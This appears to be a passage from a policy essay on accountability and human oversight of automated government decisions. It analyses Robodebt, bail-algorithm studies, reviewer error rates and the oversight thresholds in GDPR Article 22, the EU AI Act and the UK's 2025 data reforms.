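The people in charge had plenty of warning. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator's summary of the findings, notes that the scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the scheme continued despite several inquiries by oversight bodies and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. According to NACC (2026), one of the matters the Royal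 Commission referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission involved events in 2018, when the department's secretary raised concerns with its chief counsel about whether the scheme was lawful. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

Robodebt failed to track the facts, since it could raise a debt whether or not the person owed anything. Whether it also failed to track reasons depends on which reasons are relevant. If the relevant reason was the government's wish to save money, the scheme responded to it for more than four years, and it begins to look like the commander's unlawful attack, where a system was under control but put to a bad use. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the scheme plainly failed to track reasons, because the reason to recover money from someone is that she owes it. Robodebt is a good practical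 argument for his reading, because otherwise a government could claim to control any system that served its budget.

Whether Robodebt met the tracing condition depends on how the condition is worded. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone who understands the system or is "in the position to understand" it. Senior officials were surely in that position, since the method was simple division. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar outside government, wrote about the averaging in 2017 and recalls thinking that the benefits agency "couldn't possibly have done that". Robodebt therefore probably met the condition on this wording, but that helped nobody. It failed the more demanding version, which requires someone both able and motivated to prevent the harm. The weaker wording is inadequate for government because officials can satisfy it without ever asking what their system does.

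The four properties show more precisely where the failure lay. Tribunal members understood what was wrong with averaging and could set aside a debt, but they ruled on single cases and could not stop the scheme. Those who could have stopped it didn't act on what the tribunals had found. It was also hard to trace the harm back to the decisions that caused it. To reconstruct who had done what, the Royal Commission needed 303 hours of hearings, 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The anti-corruption commission was still reporting on individuals' conduct in 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended.

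### When the wrong person takes the blame

The Robodebt inquiries looked for responsibility near the top, but people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame and so protect the technology and those who chose it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Ben Wagner describes people in this position as "liable, but not in control". Their situation differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly answer for the harm, because someone else could fairly answer for it.

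Green describes the arrest of a Black man by Detroit police as the first known arrest in the United States to result from faulty facial recognition. The match was clearly wrong. Representatives of the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the investigators. The following year the police chief also blamed them on national television, citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and saying that facial recognition had not failed. By then the department had disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

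The investigators deserved some of the blame, and Green accepts that they could have been more thorough. But the police leadership, not the investigators, had chosen the system, despite considerable opposition. The technology was already known for low accuracy on Black faces, and the city had the largest share of Black residents of any American city. The police chief acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

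That figure supports part of the chief's case, since nobody should make an arrest on such evidence alone, but it also undermines his defence of the technology. A tool that is nearly always wrong is safe only if everyone who uses it treats a match as a weak tip, and the leadership was responsible for making sure they did. If the chief knew the error rate before the arrest, he had both kinds of understanding that tracing requires, and he shares responsibility with the detective. If the detective didn't know it, the department had given the responsibility to someone who lacked the relevant knowledge, even though someone else there had it.

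Green concludes that only a ban on police facial recognition can remedy the harm. The arrest alone doesn't show that a ban is necessary, because a firm rule against arresting anyone on a match without other evidence would have prevented the arrest. But he also bases his case on civil liberties and on police data showing that the department used the system almost exclusively on Black suspects, and a rule about evidence for arrests would not address those objections.

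An agency can set up a moral crumple zone before anything goes wrong. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. According to Green, the service praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics point to its limits, the service describes the output as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Advisers can then expect criticism for not using their own judgment if they follow a wrong score, and for ignoring an objective tool if they wrongly depart from a score.

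## Whether human reviewers catch a system's mistakes

It is fair to blame an Austrian job adviser for following a wrong score only if the adviser had a real chance of noticing the error. Researchers have measured how often reviewers notice such errors, in laboratories and in public offices. Most of the results are discouraging, but the exceptions share a feature that an agency could copy.

### What a reviewer needs

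Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four things a reviewer needs to do this. First, she needs the power to change the outcome, which she lacks if the stop button is broken or the organisation ignores her overrides by default. Second, she must know enough about the case and the system to recognise a risk and choose an action that would avert it. Third, she needs the self-control to decide on an action and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can boredom. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles where almost nothing happens will probably let her mind wander. Fourth, she has to want to reduce the risk. A racist who overturns a university admissions system's high rankings of applicants of colour may have power, knowledge and self-control, but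 his review makes admissions worse.

Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for dealing with the risk. On that view, the official who has a minute per claim is not fully responsible for the errors she misses. People in such positions may sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

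Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply, contains a similar list. The provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a way that enables its overseers to do five things. The table lists these five, taken from the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of July 2026, with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues match with each.

| What overseers must be able to do | Matching condition |
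|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | Knowledge |
| Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on its output | Knowledge and self-control |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knowledge |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power and self-control |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | Power and self-control |

Article 14 does not really address motives, although the Act's fines give organisations a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues also note that the article mentions the system's output but never its input. An official may interpret a score correctly and still miss that somebody entered the claimant's earnings twice.

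The article also requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no minimum time per case. It mainly concerns what the system makes possible, so an agency can buy software with a good override function and still give staff only a minute to decide whether to use it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A court could read "support" as including enough time, but that reading is open to dispute.

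Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule would be a useful safeguard against arrests like the one in Detroit, but it doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

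### When review removes more errors than it adds

A reviewer can correct a wrong output, but she can also overturn a right one. Whether review reduces errors depends on three quantities:

- *a*, the share of the system's outputs that are right
- *d*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects
- *f*, the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns

Suppose there are only two possible decisions, so that overturning a wrong output always produces the right one. Wrong outputs make up a share (1 − *a*) of all cases, and the reviewer removes (1 − *a*)*d* of the errors. Right outputs make up a share *a*, and she adds *af* new errors. Review therefore reduces the total only if

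(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*.

In the benefits agency, *a* is 0.95. Suppose the official corrects 40% of the wrong marks and overturns 3% of the right ones. She corrects 2,000 of the 5,000 wrong marks and leaves 3,000, but she also overturns 2,850 of the 95,000 right marks. The agency ends up with 5,850 errors, 850 more than if she had signed everything.

The official made 4,850 overrides, and only 41% of them were right. For a two-way decision, the inequality means that more than half of all overrides must be right. A more accurate model is also harder to improve by review. Dividing both sides of the inequality gives *d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*), so at 95% accuracy the official must be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong mark as a right one. The required ratio is 4 at 80% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. Her actual ratio is about 13, so her overrides would improve the results of a model that is 80%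 accurate but worsen those of one that is 95% accurate. An agency that upgrades its software therefore can't assume that its old review process still helps.

Counting errors treats a wrong refusal and a wrong payment as equally bad. Suppose the model marks 20,000 claims "refuse", 3,000 of them wrongly, and 80,000 claims "pay", 2,000 of them wrongly. The official's rates are the same as before for both marks.

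| | Model alone | Official reviews every mark | Official reviews only "refuse" marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 3,000 | 4,140 | 1,800 |
| Wrong payments | 2,000 | 1,710 | 2,510 |
| Total errors | 5,000 | 5,850 | 4,310 |

When the official reviews every mark, wrong refusals go up by more than a third, because there are so many rightly approved claims that overturning even 3% of them creates 2,340 new wrong refusals. When she reviews only the "refuse" marks, she removes 1,200 wrong refusals and adds 510 wrong payments. She also has nearly five minutes per claim instead of one, which might help her make fewer mistakes.

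If one kind of error does more harm than the other, the agency can multiply each side of the inequality by the harm of the errors on that side, separately for "pay" and "refuse" marks. Reviewing the "pay" marks would be worthwhile only if a wrong payment did nearly three times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Unequal harm can also justify a review that increases the total number of errors. If the official wrongly overturned 10% of the right refusals, she would add 1,700 wrong payments and remove 1,200 wrong refusals. The review would still reduce total harm if a wrong refusal did twice as much harm as a wrong payment.

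### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated systems with too little independent checking. An official makes an error of commission if she follows the software's recommendation to refuse a claim despite a payslip in the file that contradicts it. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't examine a doubtful claim because the software didn't flag it.

Psychologists described the problem long before the current systems. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military and attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about. Sterz and colleagues add that deferring to a reliable system can be rational, because other tasks also need people's limited attention.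 If nothing goes wrong for a while, people may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to research from 1999 and 2010 that Green cites. Article 14's requirement that overseers stay "aware" of the tendency therefore looks rather weak.

Green also reports that police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

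Automation bias lowers *d* in the inequality, because the reviewer catches fewer mistakes, but it also lowers *f*. Review is useless if the official defers completely, since the agency is left with its original 5,000 errors, but that is still better than the 5,850 she produced by using her own judgment. Review does harm only when the reviewer's confidence in her own judgment is misplaced.

### What experiments find on average

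*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the official in the benefits agency does.

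On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They beat people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores. That is usually considered a medium to large effect. They fell short of the better of the two by 0.23, a small effect. An agency that compares its new system with its old manual process will see an improvement, and may not notice that its reviewers are making the model's decisions worse.

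The averages combine very different results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding people lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people alone were right about fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%, so the participants must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

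This is awkward for policy because agencies usually buy a model expecting it to be more accurate than the staff it replaces, and then ask the same staff to check its work. Green describes this problem with a phrase from the 1980s, the "ironies of automation".

The experiments varied widely. Many participants were students or online workers, and their tasks may not resemble real administrative work. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the tasks and people researchers chose to study. But the sample does include doctors, and the type of participant made no significant difference, so it offers no evidence that professional status alone solves the problem.

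The results are also weak evidence about language models in government. For tasks where participants created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either party alone, but the gain was not statistically significant. These tasks also measured the quality of the product, not whether people noticed mistakes in it. There is still little evidence on public officials who review language-model drafts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* gives one reason to expect trouble: a language model advises on many subjects in the same voice, so a user who cannot check its advice on a particular subject has little basis for judging it. If a summary leaves out a doctor's letter, the official can discover the omission only by reading the whole file, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

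### Judges who override

Bail hearings provide some of the best evidence from real public decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The law directs the judges to release most people while minimising misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends). The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

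It is hard to tell whether such overrides are mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court assigns judges to cases almost at random. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would hold, so the outcomes of the people lenient judges release help to estimate how all defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who detains more people does worse only if she picks the wrong people to detain.

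About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main findings in a 2025 journal version, but the cases predate the pandemic.

These judges worked in conditions much like those in the benefits agency. They usually decided from a short report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore strong evidence against hurried discretion, but it doesn't show what the same judges would do with an hour and a proper interview. Bail decisions also depend on a forecast, unlike many benefits decisions.

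Evidence from other courts is mixed on whether advice changes decisions at all. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial. At a first hearing, the judge had to choose between releasing a person on a signature and requiring cash bail (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which reported preliminary data, found that providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It also found some signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. *Man and Machine* (2026), a literature review, concludes that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

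But Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations made a difference even where the risk predictions had not changed. So judges were responding to something besides information about risk. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge expects from a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less criticism if the person commits a crime.

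Fear of criticism can also make reviewers defer to an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra deference did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better.

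### What successful reviewers know

About 10% of the judges in the bail study did better than the algorithm. They resembled the others in age, politics and experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way as the other judges, but they seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail. The less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted to recent events. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they began to detain more people in unrelated cases, including those with low risk scores.

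The Allegheny child welfare tool is a more hopeful example. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what staff did when the tool showed them wrong scores because a fault had miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services. Staff could look up the correct information in the county's data systems and had enough autonomy to act on it, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Even Green accepts that they overrode many of the errors.

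The staff in Allegheny only had to notice that a score did not fit the family's record, without being better than the tool at predicting abuse. Noticing a mismatch is easier than finding a flaw in a statistical forecast, and an agency can design its reviews to help officials do it. The benefits agency could give the official the claimant's payslips and employer records alongside the mark. An official who sees only the model's inputs, and has less time to study them than the model's designers had, has little basis for a better decision.

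Agarwal and colleagues (2023), cited by Angelova and colleagues, similarly found that AI predictions did not help radiologists make more correct decisions on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial of bail decisions in Utah, designed to compare judges alone, judges with a risk score and the score alone. Its analysis accounts for everything the judge could read, including the written statements that police file to justify an arrest.

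### Reviewers who share the system's bias

Even a knowledgeable reviewer may not want to correct a particular kind of error. In an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. First, 528 members of the public played applicants, adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained models to predict how well each applicant would do.

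One version of the model used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while a "fair" version left both out. In 2023 the professionals chose between two applicants twelve times, with advice from one of these models or with none. The researchers told them which kind of model they had and what it favoured.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals were equally likely to follow either model, doing so in 55% of cases, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The 55% includes agreement by chance, which is common when someone picks between two applicants. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode the model to restore a preference that the researchers had removed from it.

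Incentives may explain part of this, since the professionals earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and the model that discriminated had been more accurate in training (about 92% against 85%). Participants who followed it may have wanted the money without endorsing its bias. But employers create similar pressures. In interviews, participants said they would put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends guidelines on overriding, continuous monitoring of results, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

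### Policies that assume review works

Governments have mostly written their policies as if reviewers were reliable. Green examined 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidance, on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policy expects, and when they do, it is usually to express doubt.

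One of the two flaws Green finds in these policies is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages agencies to have someone approve the decisions without really reviewing them, and letting people override an algorithm often makes decisions worse. Under the policies that call for meaningful input, reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it. Green replies that judges already have the freedom to disagree and use it badly, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice, and that even people who don't follow an algorithm start to give more weight to whatever it emphasises. In experiments with simulated court decisions, seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

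Green's other objection is that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided that they used their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If a court approves of the score because it changed nothing, there is no reason to use it. And if the court trusted the score only with a judge there to correct it, it needed evidence that judges do so.

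Green wrote before most of the recent evidence, and much of what he cites concerns risk scores and laboratory predictions. The bail study and the meta-analysis have since strengthened his case that average reviewers do badly when the system is better than they are. They also give reason to limit that case, because some reviewers add value, and Allegheny shows that ordinary staff can catch errors when they have access to the right record. His objection to policies that require human oversight still holds, because a government that has never tested its reviewers doesn't know whether they are among the exceptions. He would require agencies to produce evidence from such tests before they adopt an algorithm.

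### Changing the reviewer's job

Agencies often try to help reviewers by explaining the model's output, and Article 14 points them toward this by mentioning interpretation tools. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. Some studies Green cites found that transparency made people worse at detecting a model's errors. An explanation may still help a claimant challenge a refusal, but an agency should not count on it to help officials find the model's errors.

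Having the reviewer decide before she sees the advice seems more useful. Seeing a score first anchors her judgment. A judge who has seen a high risk score, for example, tends to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues and Green both cite experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice, or made better use of advice, when they had to think about the case first. Users like systems that require this less. The method also takes longer, since an official can't form an independent view of a claim in the minute she now spends on it.

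Most other improvements therefore depend on limiting workload. Research on automation bias suggests that people check less when they are overloaded, but it doesn't establish how many claims a person can safely review per day. An agency would have to find its own limit by varying the workload and measuring *d* and *f*. The agency can also reduce the number of claims to review. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, that answer takes effect automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks this made the combined decisions of the person and the software more accurate. In the benefits agency, the official would see only the claims for which both "pay" and "refuse" remained possible, so she would miss the seasonal workers' claims that the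 model scored as certain refusals.

To measure *d*, the agency can put test cases with known wrong marks among the ordinary claims. If the official corrects 80 out of 200, her rate is 40%, give or take about 7 percentage points. Measuring *f* takes a larger sample, because small differences matter more. With *d* at 0.40, review breaks even when *f* is about 2.1%, and the agency would need around 1,500 claims with confirmed right marks to distinguish 3% from 2.1%. Test cases might also improve officials' performance if they learn afterwards what they missed, but the evidence is indirect. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who meet a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later.

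Job design can also affect reviewers' motives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy, partly because people who find their job satisfying are more likely to want to do it well. Accountability is harder to get right. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for some overrides, which may prevent careless ones. But Sterz and colleagues warn that an official who must file a report each time she disagrees may keep quiet about errors she has noticed. An agency could avoid this pressure by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the official agreed with the model.

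### What an agreement rate can't show

An official who agrees with a model 95% of the time may still be reviewing its decisions carefully. If the model is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95% of the time. Yet some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, and an auditor who sees such agreement may suspect that the review is nominal. The table compares five reviewers of the same 100,000 claims.

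| Reviewer | Overrides | Agreement | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 100% | 5,000 |
| Overrides one mark in twenty at random | 5,000 | 95% | 9,500 |
| Corrects 40% of wrong marks, overturns 3% of right ones | 4,850 | about 95% | 5,850 |
| Overrides only with proof, and finds it for 20% of wrong marks | 1,000 | 99% | 4,000 |
| Makes no mistakes | 5,000 | 95% | 0 |

Three of these reviewers have almost the same agreement rate, although one removes every error and another nearly doubles the number of errors. The reviewer who waits for proof agrees with the model more often than the official in the worked example and does considerably better. Among the real judges in the bail study, the successful and unsuccessful ones overrode the algorithm at similar rates. Angelova and colleagues also cite 2018 research in which hiring managers who more often overrode a recommendation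 ended up with worse employees.

Setting a target for overrides would therefore be a mistake, because officials could meet it by overturning correct marks, which are far easier to find than incorrect ones. Green adds that an agency should improve or stop using a model that needs frequent correction.

Agreement becomes informative when the auditor knows which marks are wrong. An official who signs all 200 test cases that have wrong marks is not reviewing anything, whatever her overall agreement rate. If she records her own decision before she sees the mark, the auditor can also check whether she changes it afterwards, and in which direction. The time she spends on each file is weaker evidence, because a file can be open without anyone reading it.

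## Meaningful human involvement as a legal threshold

Whether a review is real or nominal can also determine which law applies. Many rules on automated decisions cover only those made without human involvement, so an organisation can escape the rules by adding a person to the process.

Suppose a law requires a benefits agency to tell claimants when a machine alone has refused them, explain the refusal and have a person reconsider it on request. An agency that refuses 20,000 claimants a year this way would owe these duties to all of them, but to none if an official signs each refusal before it goes out. The agency escapes the duties even if the official signs without reading the files, which is much cheaper than studying them, so the law rewards nominal review unless someone checks. The claimant is then worse off than if the agency had openly automated the refusal, because she gets neither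 a real review nor the rights meant to make up for its absence.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The manager of an official who signs 100,000 claims a year may sincerely believe the official is reviewing them, and the official may believe it too.

### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such effects, so whether the right applies in the benefits agency depends on whether the decision is based "solely" on automated processing.

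There are three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to "special category" data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. Public agencies usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Britain's Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets a computer make benefits decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation.

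European data protection regulators wrote in guidelines finalised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. They said oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The official with a minute per claim has the authority and perhaps the competence, but she can't consider all the relevant data in a long file. On the regulators' reading, many of her signatures are token gestures, and those decisions are solely automated even though she signed them. The test's weakness is that outsiders can seldom apply it. An organisation chart shows who has authority, and a training record suggests who is competent, but neither shows whether the official used either on a particular claim.

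### When the score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, one company ran the algorithm and the human involved in the decision worked for another. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

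The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, since the applicant would have had nobody to ask if the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, denied making a decision. The tracing condition is meant to prevent the same problem, where one party understands the system and another is responsible for it.

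The ruling matters to public bodies that use scores. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court relied on it later that month in a case about the employment service's algorithm. The court sent the case back to a lower court to examine how far the score determined advisers' decisions, so the service could no longer settle the matter by pointing out that an adviser made the final choice.

It is unclear how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. This is weaker evidence of strong reliance than it seems, because a careful bank would also refuse most people with poor scores if the scores were accurate. A high agreement rate is weak evidence for the same reason. A court can find out what the bank does with wrong scores only if the bank has kept good records.

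### Symbolic review at Uber

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that employees in a specialist team had investigated and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the human involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, or that they had heard the drivers' side.

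After this ruling, an organisation that relies on human involvement should expect to have to prove it. A benefits agency would need to show what its officials looked at, what they knew about the model and what happened when they disagreed with its output. But a court asks for this evidence only when somebody sues. The drivers had a trade union's help in doing so, and a benefits claimant may not suspect that a model flagged her file.

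### A threshold based on the task

The EU's AI Act also has a threshold, but a signature alone does not take a system outside it. The Act classifies AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that would otherwise be high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

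- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already finished
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment

A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Software that sorts a benefits agency's incoming letters by type would probably be exempt. The model that marks claims "pay" or "refuse" would not be, because it influences the outcome and almost certainly profiles claimants. Once the high-risk rules begin to apply, the AI Act will require the agency to provide human oversight for that model, whereas adding an official can release an agency from its duties under Article 22.

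Organisations may still try to get around Article 6(3) by describing the system as minor. The supplier makes the initial assessment and has to document it. A supplier might call a language model that summarises claimants' files "preparatory", which would be reasonable if officials also read the files. If they read only the summary, the tool has materially influenced the decision. Whether the exemption applies therefore depends on whether officials have time to read the files, which the supplier may not know.

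### Britain replaces the ban

Britain kept the GDPR as the "UK GDPR" when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). They replace a general prohibition with narrow exceptions by a general permission with safeguards. The change can fairly be called deregulation, since the government described the result as a "more permissive framework" (quoted in Wiggin, *Automated Decision-Making*).

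Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the idea behind the European regulators' test into statute. Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling.

Article 22B contains the remaining restrictions. A solely automated decision that uses special category data is still unlawful unless it meets one of two conditions described by Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Either the decision must rest entirely on the person's explicit consent, or there must be a substantial public interest and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Organisations also cannot use "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for using personal data that the Act created, as their legal basis for solely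 automated decisions.

Article 22C sets the safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London Councils, points out that in data protection law, human review therefore helps to determine whether a decision was solely automated and is also a compliance task in its own right. An agency that fully automates a significant decision must still provide human review afterwards if a claimant asks for it.

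Article 22D allows a minister to make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but normally cannot amend them. A minister could use this power to rule out one-minute reviews or to declare them sufficient. If they were declared sufficient, an agency that used them could stop applying the safeguards without changing how it reviews decisions.

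The reform reduced duties for both public and private organisations, but more for private ones. Under the old rules, an employer using software to reject job applicants had to argue that this was necessary for a contract, or obtain explicit consent from people who were hardly free to refuse. The employer can now rely on its own legitimate interests, provided that it uses no special category data and offers the safeguards. A benefits agency with statutory authority to decide by computer gained less, because an exception in the old rules probably already covered it. For disability claims, which depend on health data, the agency still needs both that authority and a substantial public interest.

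### The arguments in Parliament

Ministers argued that the old exceptions were unclear and discouraged useful automation, and that the safeguards would protect the rights that mattered. They said the power to define human involvement would let them update the law as technology changed. Opponents in the House of Lords, including the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, objected that the bill weakened protection just as automated decisions were becoming more common. They also distrusted the ministerial power because the scope of the safeguards would depend on it.

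The dispute continued after the Act passed. According to Computer Weekly, Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the government had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, was less alarmed. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

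"Decimated" is too strong for state benefits, where Parliament had authorised decisions by computer long before. It is more accurate for job applicants, who lost a ban that protected them by default. They kept a right to challenge decisions, but unlike the ban, it helps only those who know about it and have the time and confidence to use it.

The problem of nominal review also provides an argument for the reform. Under a ban, adding a reviewer could make an unlawful system lawful. For decisions that use ordinary data, it now mostly spares the organisation from having to offer safeguards, so organisations have less to gain from pretending that a person decides. A manager who knows that the official cannot review 100,000 claims can admit that the decisions are automated, offer the safeguards and give the official something more useful to do. This argument fails for special category data, where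 the old incentive survives. It also assumes that offering safeguards is less burdensome than having an official sign off decisions, which may not be true.

### What the regulator would count

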